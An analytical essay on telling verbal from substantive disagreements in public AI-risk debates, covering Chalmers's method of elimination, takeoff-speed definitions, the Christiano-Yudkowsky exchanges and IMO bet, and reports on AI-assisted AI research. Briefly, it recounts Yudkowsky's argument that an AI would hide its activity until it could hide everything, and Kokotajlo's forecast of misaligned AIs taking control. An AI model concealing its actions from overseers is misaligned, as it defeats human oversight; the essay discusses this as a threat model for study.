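# Verbal and Substantive Disagreement in Public Arguments About AI Risk

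## What makes a dispute verbal, and how can one tell?

People who argue in public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use words such as "intelligence", "understanding", "takeoff" and "doom" in different senses. Some of their disputes are therefore about language, with both sides agreeing on what the machines do or will do but not on what to call it. Other disputes are about the machines themselves. The participants fall roughly into skeptics, who argue that catastrophic risk from AI is low, distant or badly described, and advocates, who argue that it is serious enough to act on now. Neither label implies who is right. Philosophers have long tried to separate disputes about words from disputes about facts, including in debates that have nothing to do with computers.

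William James, in the lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), describes an argument among his camping party about a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the far side runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The campers agreed on how the man and the squirrel moved, but were evenly split over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, the south, the west and back to the north, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time.

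Most of the party accepted this, but one or two of the more heated disputants called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant plain English "round". Their complaint deserves more sympathy than James gives it. People seldom think they are arguing about a word, and an outsider who tells them they are can seem to be dodging the question.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers defines the kind of dispute the anecdote illustrates. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. Chalmers rejects two simpler proposals. The first is to have each party define the word and then check whether they still disagree. This test can't be applied when the parties have no definitions to give. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists, against Linnaeus, that the whale is a fish, while granting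 that it has lungs and warm blood. The two need not differ on any fact about whales, and neither need have a definition of "fish". The second proposal is that a dispute is verbal when the parties assert different things with the same words. But suppose both campers intend "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and English speakers mean exactly one thing. Then the campers are discussing the same claim and one of them is wrong, but their argument is as pointless as before. Chalmers therefore defines verbal disputes by their cause, and offers a rough test, which is whether the disagreement would go away if the parties came to agree on what the word means.

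Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the people disagreeing, not just on the sentence they dispute. Two people who agree that the man went round some animal, but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, can argue over the same sentence that divided James's camp, and their dispute will be about a fact. Likewise, we can only judge whether a dispute over "AI will take over" is verbal by looking at what the particular people in it disagree about.

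Many disputes are partly verbal. The two people mean different things by the same sentence, but they also disagree about at least one of those things. Chalmers points out that agreement can also be verbal, when two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently.

### Barring the word

People often struggle to say what they mean by a word, so a method that starts by asking for definitions will often stall. Chalmers's method of elimination doesn't require them. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original one and not merely verbal. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a closely related substantive dispute, and the parties can argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal,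 with one kind of exception.

Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed term and look for a remaining disagreement that is part of the original dispute. On his working definition, a disagreement over a new sentence is part of the original dispute if reasonable parties who came to agree that the new sentence is true would then agree that the old one is true, and likewise if they came to agree that it is false. People arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without the word "murderer", about whether he used the knife. When people who know Pluto's size and orbit argue over whether it is a planet, it is hard to find anything they still disagree about once "planet" is barred. They may disagree over whether astronomers should choose their terms for scientific convenience, but settling that would settle the question about Pluto only by settling how to use "planet", and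 Chalmers does not count such cases.

This method can also classify one dispute as substantive and another as verbal even when both are stated in the same words. A compatibilist says that free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens, and an incompatibilist denies it. When they stop using the term "free will", some compatibilists and incompatibilists still disagree about whether anyone in a deterministic world is morally responsible for anything, so their dispute is substantive. Others find they agree that determinism allows a modest degree of responsibility but rules out the stronger degree that would justify retribution. Their dispute was verbal, because they disagreed only about which degree "free will" requires.

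Chalmers offers a shortcut, the subscript gambit, for disputes of the form "What is X?" Say one party holds that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. The parties stop using the word "freedom", call the two abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂, and check whether they disagree about either. They may, for example, disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they agree about everything the two abilities do and how valuable each is, someone may still object that they have not settled which is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that the only question left is how people use the word, which linguists and pollsters can answer.

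The method cannot be applied mechanically, because it requires a disagreement that is "not merely verbal" and so uses the notion it was supposed to test. Chalmers offers it as a way to judge unclear cases by clear ones. He is not attached to the label either, and in a footnote to a revised version of the paper, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he invites anyone who dislikes "verbal" to call these disputes "schmerbal".

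Advocates in the AI risk debate mostly know the technique by another name, which comes from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent of them. Yudkowsky, in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), took it from a Hasbro party game in which a player must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound; Barry says that it does not. Without the word "sound", Albert is talking about acoustic vibrations and Barry about auditory experiences, and they no longer collide. If Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live, rewording should not help, because they expect to see different things. (A reader objected beneath the essay that it might. Albert could have in mind the poisonous herb and Barry a tea made from the conifer of the same name. The remedy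 is to bar "hemlock" too, and Chalmers likewise allows for repeating the procedure on whatever word causes trouble next.)

Yudkowsky also saw the danger of verbal agreement. He wrote that if a group of futurists were asked whether there will be Artificial Intelligence within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on the consensus. If they were forbidden to use that phrase, "computers" or "think", they might turn out to expect quite different things. He was guessing and offered no survey, but the example is a useful warning against measuring agreement by how many people say yes.

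His rule is stricter than Chalmers's. He forbids short synonyms, as does the entry *Rationalist Taboo* on the forum LessWrong, but he also forbids coining a replacement word. Speakers must instead "describe outward observables and interior mechanisms." A subscripted term such as "freedom₁" would break that rule. In practice, a subscript does little harm so long as both parties can see the description it abbreviates, and it makes the discussion much shorter.

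Readers immediately tried the game on Yudkowsky's own vocabulary. One asked for an explanation of "Friendly AI", roughly an AI that reliably acts for humanity's good, without the word "friendly". Another replied that it was a process steering the universe towards "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". The questioner then asked for an explanation without "shared", "strong" or "attractor". Yudkowsky conceded that the game fails when the listener lacks the groundwork, as with calculus for someone who has no algebra. That limit is fair, but a speaker who cannot explain a term any further can also use it as an excuse.

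### When the vocabulary runs out

Some disputes are substantive even though the parties cannot restate them without the disputed vocabulary, and these are the exception to Chalmers's method. For example, a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about when an act is right. If they cannot use "right", they will say "ought", and if they cannot use that either, they will choose another moral word. Without any moral words, they may agree about every remaining property of the act, such as who does it and what results, and still disagree about whether to do it. Chalmers concludes that they have run out of relevant vocabulary, not that their dispute is verbal. He calls this a bedrock dispute, meaning a substantive disagreement that the method cannot reduce to a simpler one. His other candidates are disputes over what exists and over consciousness. Two people may agree on everything about a mouse's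 brain and behaviour but disagree about whether there is anything it is like to be a mouse.

The obvious way to abuse the idea of bedrock is to invoke it whenever an argument goes badly. Chalmers says that one can make this move only rarely, and he contrasts "ought" with "car". If two people agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a car, nobody thinks they have found a deep fact about cars. A person who claims bedrock for a word should give some reason to think it is more like "ought" than like "car".

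Philosophers do not agree on whether disputes over the words that matter most here, such as "consciousness", are verbal or substantive. Daniel Dennett, as Chalmers reports him, held that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, further questions about its consciousness are empty. Chalmers thinks a substantive question remains. The method of elimination cannot decide between them, because they disagree about what it means when no disagreement can be stated without the disputed word. Yudkowsky's instruction to stick to observables and mechanisms, taken literally, seems to presuppose Dennett's view.

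### When the word is worth fighting over

Even a wholly verbal dispute can have important consequences. Chalmers's examples are mostly legal. What counts as "murder" or "marriage" may in some sense be a question about words, but the answer changes people's lives. Contracts can also depend on what a word means. In a Monty Python sketch, a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting mere contradiction, and whether he has received what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument.

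Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how people carry on such disputes without noticing. Suppose two cooks taste a pot of chili, and one says it is spicy while the other says it is not spicy at all. They agree about the taste, and there is no official threshold for spiciness that either has got wrong. They are settling where the threshold should be, which matters because in most kitchens cooks stop adding chili once they agree to call a dish spicy. Each says something true in their own sense of "spicy," but they disagree about how to use the word. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Telling a newcomer who counts as "tall" around here is different, because it only reports how people already use the word.

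Their weightier example is torture. Suppose one speaker says waterboarding is torture, following the United Nations definition, which requires only severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The other denies it, following a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. James could correctly tell them that they mean different things by the word, but this would not help much. Whichever definition prevails will affect what interrogators may do to prisoners, so the choice between definitions is what is worth arguing about.

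Plunkett and Sundell caution that the topic of a verbal dispute need not be the reason people are having it. Callers to a sports radio programme once argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an "athlete" and so belonged on a list of the century's greatest. On Plunkett and Sundell's reading, the callers were arguing about a word, and perhaps they cared about it because they disagreed over whether a horse deserves that kind of honour. One way to find out why a verbal dispute is so heated is to ask what would change if everyone accepted one side's use of the label.

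Their analysis is compatible with Chalmers's. He says that the argument over Pluto is best understood as one about what "planet" ought to mean, and that such questions are substantive. They differ mostly in emphasis, since he wants to get past the word to the subject, while they point out that what the word should mean is sometimes part of what people disagree about.

### A verbal dispute about a serious question

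*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (Knoll, 2021) argues that calling a dispute verbal is different from calling it trivial. Anna, a German speaker who has mixed up her English numbers, says that one billion is 10⁶, and Ben disagrees. Anna means a million, Ben means 10⁹, and they agree on all the arithmetic. Philosophers who write on the subject, including Carrie Jenkins and Brendan Balcerak Jackson, would call this dispute merely verbal because the speakers use a key word differently and don't disagree about the matter being discussed.

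Whether a question is substantive is a separate issue, which Knoll addresses by generalising an account by the philosopher Ted Sider. On this account, a yes-or-no question lacks substance if it contains an expression with at least two equally good candidate meanings, and the right answer is yes on one and no on the other. For example, the answer to "Is the pope a bachelor?" is yes if "bachelor" means an unmarried man and no if it means an unmarried man who is eligible to marry, and neither meaning seems better. "Was Kant a bachelor?" passes this test because the answer is yes on both meanings.

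Misunderstanding occurs between people, while lack of substance belongs to a question, so either can occur without the other. If one person says that geese live by "the bank" and means the river, and another denies it and means the financial institution, they are talking past each other, but Sider declines to call the dispute nonsubstantive. Conversely, two people who use "bachelor" in exactly the same sense could really disagree about the pope if one of them believed that he had secretly married. Similarly, showing that a skeptic and an advocate misunderstood each other about AI "doom" tells us something about their conversation, but it does not make the danger smaller or the question of its size less serious.

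### What remains to disagree about

People can disagree about several kinds of thing. Suppose a firm's managers are deciding whether to let an AI agent run the payroll. They may disagree about a definition, such as whether the agent is "autonomous" if a clerk can stop it. Even if they agree on the words, they may disagree about a fact, such as how many payslips the agent got wrong last month, or about a forecast, such as whether it will get fewer wrong next year. They may disagree about causes, with one manager blaming the model for last month's errors and another blaming the firm's untidy records. They may also disagree about values, such as how much it matters if an employee is paid late.

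Elimination deals only with the definition. The other four need different remedies and are easily confused. For example, two managers who accept the same error count may make opposite forecasts because they explain the errors differently. Recounting last month's payslips will not change either forecast.

A crux is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Most of the claims on which two people differ are not cruxes. If one manager would approve the payroll agent on learning that it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks do, its error rate is her crux. If her colleague objects that nobody would be accountable for the mistakes, he can accept everything she says about error rates and still vote no. A double crux is a crux that both parties share and on which they hold opposite views. A method for finding one is also called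 double crux. Chalmers's condition for one dispute being part of another is similar, since it also depends on whether settling one claim would settle another. But a crux can be merely evidence for the main claim, whereas the disputes Chalmers ultimately seeks must help explain what the original dispute was about.

### A three-step test

For a particular exchange about AI, most of this reduces to a short procedure:

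1. Restate both claims without the disputed word or its synonyms.
2. Ask whether the parties would still predict different observations.
3. Ask whether they would still choose different actions.

If the answer to both questions is no, the dispute was probably verbal. The last two steps owe more to James than to Chalmers. James held that a dispute deserves to be taken seriously only if it would make a practical difference who is right. He quotes the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald on his colleagues' long quarrel over certain "tautomerous" compounds. Some chemists said that an unstable hydrogen atom oscillated inside these compounds, and others said that the compounds were unstable mixtures of two substances. Ostwald thought the quarrel unreal because no experimental fact could depend on which side was right. That is a strong claim, since it is much easier to establish that nobody has yet thought of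 a deciding experiment than that there could not be one. A "no" at the second step is therefore always provisional.

Suppose Ruth says that a chatbot understands leases, and Tomas says that it understands nothing and only predicts the next word. To apply the test, they restate their views without using "understands", "grasps" or "comprehends". Ruth now says that the chatbot, given a lease that is new to it, answers a tenant's questions correctly about as often as a paralegal would. Tomas says that it produces those answers by computing likely continuations of text, and that it has never rented a flat or lost a deposit. Each accepts what the other now says. So far their dispute is verbal, like the campers' dispute about the squirrel in William James's example.

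Suppose someone takes fifty leases and adds to each a pair of clauses that contradict each other in some unusual way. Ruth expects the chatbot to catch at least forty of the contradictions. Tomas expects it to catch fewer than twenty, because he thinks it does well only on leases much like those in its training data. Their dispute was partly verbal, but they also disagree about this forecast, which they could settle in an afternoon, and about the causes behind it.

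Even if both had expected forty, it would still be worth taking the third step and asking whether they would let the chatbot approve leases with no lawyer checking. Suppose Ruth would, but Tomas would not, because he thinks a tenant who loses a home over a missed clause should have a person to hold responsible. That is a difference in values, and testing another fifty leases would not resolve it. Or suppose they would both keep the lawyer, but the housing authority lets only a reviewer who "understands" a lease certify it. Then Ruth and Tomas have a good reason to bring back the barred word and argue over what it means, since the authority's decision depends on that.

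Tomas could still reply that he meant all along that the chatbot has no experience of understanding anything. He and Ruth might then agree about all fifty leases and about what to do with the chatbot, but still disagree about whether it has that experience. By the test, that remaining dispute would be verbal. Dennett would probably have called it empty, and Chalmers might well call it bedrock.

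## Do people who argue about a fast or slow takeoff mean the same thing?

"Takeoff" is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who argue about its speed are often measuring different things. Some are concerned with how long it takes, and others with whether progress is smooth, so that each system is only slightly better than the one before. Still others want to know whether a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else, or how fast the world economy will grow. A takeoff can be fast on one measure and slow on another. For example, it might be smooth but over in a year, or take ten years and still leave one company more powerful than everyone else.

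The best-known definition by elapsed time comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous, which makes the durations hard to compare. Someone who measures from when AI can do a fifth of all jobs will predict a longer takeoff than someone who measures from when it can do all of them, even if both expect the same events.

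The forum post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* also proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) humanity can do between human-level and superhuman AI, instead of by how much time passes. If better tools had made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, three days of work would equal 300 days at the old pace, and a very short takeoff might still leave people in control. This is probably close to what most people worry about when they ask about speed, but it is much harder to measure than days.

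### One project against the rest of the world

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which now make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Its publisher describes the subject as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Scott Alexander, who read the debate as it happened, recalls in the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies.

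Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could leave everyone else behind, though both descriptions make the debate sound like one about elapsed time. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI able to improve its own design might go from insignificance to being far more capable than anything else on Earth in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected useful improvements to come from many teams, who would sell, copy and build on them, so that no leader would get very far ahead. He did not think that growth would stay slow. Earlier in 2008 he had argued that the world economy might come to double every week to every month if the next economic transition resembled the arrival of farming and of industry.

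We can state this disagreement without the words "takeoff", "foom", "fast" or "slow". A project that produces a thousandth as much as the rest of the world must double its output about ten more times than the rest of the world does to catch up, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If both double every month, the project will still produce only a thousandth as much after a year. If the rest of the world doubles every twenty years and the project every two, the project will catch up in about twenty-two years without any very sudden change. Yudkowsky expected some project to gain those ten doublings before its rivals could respond, and Hanson did not.

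They would also prepare differently. If one AI will be able to act without constraint, almost everything depends on its goals, whereas laws, contracts and competition will still matter if thousands of firms and AIs stay roughly equal in power. The dispute was substantive, so agreeing on a vocabulary would not have ended it.

In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that DeepMind's Go and protein-folding systems and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had refuted Hanson's expectation that specialised systems would progress smoothly, with some rival always 90% as good. These systems are a real problem for the view that AI always improves in small steps, but they are weaker evidence about the question debated in 2008, because neither DeepMind nor OpenAI outgrew the rest of the world by building them.

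### Four years or one

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition does not depend on how long the takeoff lasts or on the progress of a single project.

Doubling in one year means growth of 100%. Doubling over four years at a steady rate g requires (1 + g)⁴ = 2, so g is about 19% a year. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano put world growth at 3–4%, at which output takes about twenty years to double. So even a "slow" takeoff includes four years in which the economy grows about five times as fast as it does now. The definition depends only on the order of events, so takeoff is fast if annual growth reaches 100% without first averaging about 19% for four years.

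A takeoff can be slow by this definition even though nearly anyone would call it fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, describes a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people. World output is therefore human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. In the version below, human output grows by 3% a year and world output starts at 100.

| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
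|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 1.4 | 100 | |
| 1 | 101.6 | 4.1 | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 104.6 | 12.3 | 117 | 11% |
| 3 | 107.8 | 37.0 | 145 | 24% |
| 4 | 111.0 | 111.0 | 222 | 53% |
| 5 | 114.3 | 333.0 | 447 | just over 100% |

In one hypothetical takeoff, world output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth. This is slow by Christiano's definition, but Bostrom, who counts elapsed time, would presumably call it moderate. People living through it would see AI's share of world output rise from just over 1% to about three-quarters in five years. Economic statistics would give them little warning, because growth in the first year is 6%, barely above the 5.5% that Christiano found on Wikipedia for 2006–2007.

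Tom Davidson, who built a much more detailed model of this kind, thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson predicts AIs will take about three years to go from a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

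The word "slow" also misleads people about dates. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a LessWrong user admits to having long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. Christiano, who popularised the term, expected takeoff to be both smoother and later, which made the two easy to confuse. The user weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be quicker on average, because if mediocre AI is already useful, people will use it to build better AI and the feedback will start earlier. The user proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and complains that the old terms have "wasted a ton of time" on LessWrong and are likely to confuse policymakers next.

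Christiano had made a similar point when he wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a bigger effect sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the whole process, including the large impact, to come later, counting from the present. But Christiano was counting from the arrival of superintelligence, and meant that AI would transform the world well before then.

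The word "slow" is now a poor guide to Christiano's dates. He appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, and Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he thinks there is a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

### What the 2021 conversation was about

Much of the disagreement remains if we replace "slow" with "smooth". Christiano said it was mainly about what happens before superintelligent AI arrives, and that he expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the economy would grow at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

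Christiano's definition does not fit this forecast well. An economy whose members have all died has not doubled its output in any ordinary sense. Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI's consumption of the solar system as a one-year doubling, and on that reading he was sure that no four-year doubling would come first. But he found it strange to talk about world output at all. He thought the economy was held back by regulation, not by a shortage of cleverness. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, but then spent years getting permission to sell it. AI could therefore become very capable without changing the growth figures much. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and that it was unlikely that every jurisdiction would refuse to build them.

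The underlying disagreement was about precursors. Christiano held that earlier systems would have been able to do practically the same things as a world-ending system. On his view, if one system can foom in a day, then years earlier there was one that could foom in a month, and the earlier one would have done so first. Yudkowsky thought this inference invalid, because an earlier system might have 95% of the technology but far less than 10% of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

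The argument was sharpest over self-improvement. Christiano argued that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission in a nuclear pile causes. Over ten thousand generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks a reaction to less than a ten-thousandth of its size, while a factor of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times larger. If AI research has a similar threshold, the mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

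Christiano accepted that there would be feedback. He expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the point when it was improving as fast as they were, and he saw no reason for it to start out doubling every ten seconds. In one of his illustrations, AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then does so again after another six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would come within a year of the first. Something would presumably interrupt the sequence before then, but "slow" is again an unusual word for progress this fast.

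Christiano and Yudkowsky did expect different histories, but they struggled to find a difference that would show up in time to be useful. They considered betting on Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that it might quickly reach an income of less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He offered to bet that it would not follow Christiano's curve, but Christiano did not accept, since only a big jump in value would have surprised him. They also considered betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in one year. Christiano thought this very likely to happen before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky would not "get to win until doom" if they bet on this.

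Christiano eventually said he could accept a crux that led to no empirical disagreements in advance, but that Yudkowsky should then stop claiming credit for his worldview's predictions. That seems fair, but their dispute was still substantive even though they failed to find a bet, because they expected the last years before superintelligence to go differently.

One of Christiano's expectations has since become easier to check. Asked what "get crazy" would mean, he suggested Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, with investment across the industry reaching the trillions. Yudkowsky thought that picture was "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Bao Yilong (2026), in a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, puts Google's spending on AI data centres and related equipment at about $200 billion for 2026. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy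 officer, described recursive self-improvement as the central investment case for the whole industry's spending. This counts in Christiano's favour, but less than it would if the data centres didn't also serve paying customers.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a topic on which their numerical predictions differed. Yudkowsky had first suggested several developments that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect a company to spend that much on one model until after the dangerous period. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

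Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the terms of a bet on whether an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing competition called the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

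Even these terms left some room for argument. Yudkowsky had disliked the Grand Challenge's rule that the AI must be open source before the contest, and had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano said the largest confusion was between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO".

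The stakes were "epistemic credit", which Christiano measured in bits. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold, and Christiano gave 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit because he had given it twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%. Both men thought gold was unlikely, so Yudkowsky could win the bet without having predicted that an AI would win gold.

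Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* appeared shortly before the July 2025 contest, when no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. At the contest, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. One commenter on Christiano's post at first doubted that OpenAI's result met the exact standards of the bet. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

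Neither system solved problem 6, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. The year before, in 2024, Google DeepMind's systems did solve problem 6, but the rule counted problem 3 as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. They did not solve problem 3. Yudkowsky was closer to right about gold medals, but Christiano's doubts about the hardest problems held up through 2025.

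Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those are large changes, and he deserves credit for committing to them. But he had also explained why the bet was a poor test of the main dispute. He expects smooth progress in crowded, well-funded and economically important fields, and automated theorem proving in 2022 was none of these. There was hardly a trend to extrapolate. A surprise there is mostly evidence that his intuitions about Olympiad problems were off. One commenter, reading the result years later, had understandably lost track of what "the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

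### Is AI already improving itself?

By 2026 the argument had moved to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps develop more capable AI, which then helps even more. In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

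About a month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The apparent contradiction disappears when we replace the term "recursive self-improvement" with what each source means by it. The News International uses it for AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. In that sense, any lab whose engineers use AI to work on the next model is already doing it. Sekhon means something much stronger. At a conference that Bao covered in August, he said that true recursive self-improvement would mean models independently redesigning their whole architecture and developing new models, in a continuing loop. He said that current technology was far from this, and called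 the present use of models to design parts of other models a precursor, much as engineers once used steam engines to make the next generation of steam engines.

Kavukcuoglu is saying that AI did much of the work behind the lab's recent models. The October finding is that the models were not improving faster than before, and Sekhon is saying that no model yet designs its successors by itself. All three can be true, so at least part of the apparent conflict is verbal.

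The two sides may also disagree about causes. If AI is a "major factor" in progress, then progress would presumably have been much slower without it. The trend could still be steady if each advance takes more work than the last and AI has been supplying the extra work. But we would also see a steady trend if AI made little difference, perhaps because engineers spent the time they saved on checking its code. To tell which is true, a lab could have some of its teams work without AI for six months and compare the results. The experiment would be expensive, and a lab racing its competitors has little reason to run it. Until one does, people who report a "speed-up" should say whether they are comparing this year with last year or work done with AI with work done without it.

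They should also say which company they mean. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that AI is "already dramatically speeding up" progress at the frontier, and cites an assessment by METR, an evaluation organisation whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. Progress could be speeding up at Anthropic even if DeepMind's own figures correctly show a steady trend there.

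### A gap between two probabilities

The trading firm Jane Street hosted an in-person debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011, and Patel (2026) mentions in a sponsor's note in *Noam Brown* that it has announced a successor for October 2026. Two of the four panellists, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, also met on Patel's podcast the following month. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he had thought.

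Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Neither estimate depends on whether anyone calls the process fast. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% "over the next three years", which would run slightly later, to late 2029.

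Erdil also described the mechanism he doubts, which he calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computing power is fixed, and the supply of data not generated by AIs is roughly fixed too. Better AIs use these resources more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that this loop will continue for many orders of magnitude before stopping, so that something like ten years of progress happens in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

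Erdil and Kokotajlo's question differs from the one that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, because a software-only singularity could happen at several companies at once, with none outgrowing the others. It is much closer to the one Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about when they discussed neutrons, but Erdil and Kokotajlo specify a mechanism, an outcome and an approximate date.

The explosion is also a better subject for a bet than the Olympiad was. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50% and Erdil's as 20%, Kokotajlo would gain about 1.3 bits on Erdil if the explosion came in time, and Erdil would gain about 0.7 on Kokotajlo if it did not. Each would learn something from losing. But as Christiano noticed in 2021, one side can win only when it may be too late for anyone to use the information.

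Patel reports that both men consider the difference between their probabilities fairly small, and that both think even the lower one calls for a serious plan. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control, with misaligned AIs "running the show in a couple years". Some of this may become clearer in 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

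## Is the quarrel over general intelligence about the word or about machines?

Several AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Many forecasts of catastrophe begin with its arrival. In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

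The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives both arguments. LeCun holds that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is specialised and our sense of being general is an illusion. He says "we suck" at chess, for example, because the brain lacks the memory to search through many lines of play at once. He also points out that computers have done calculus for decades, yet robots still can't do what any cat can.

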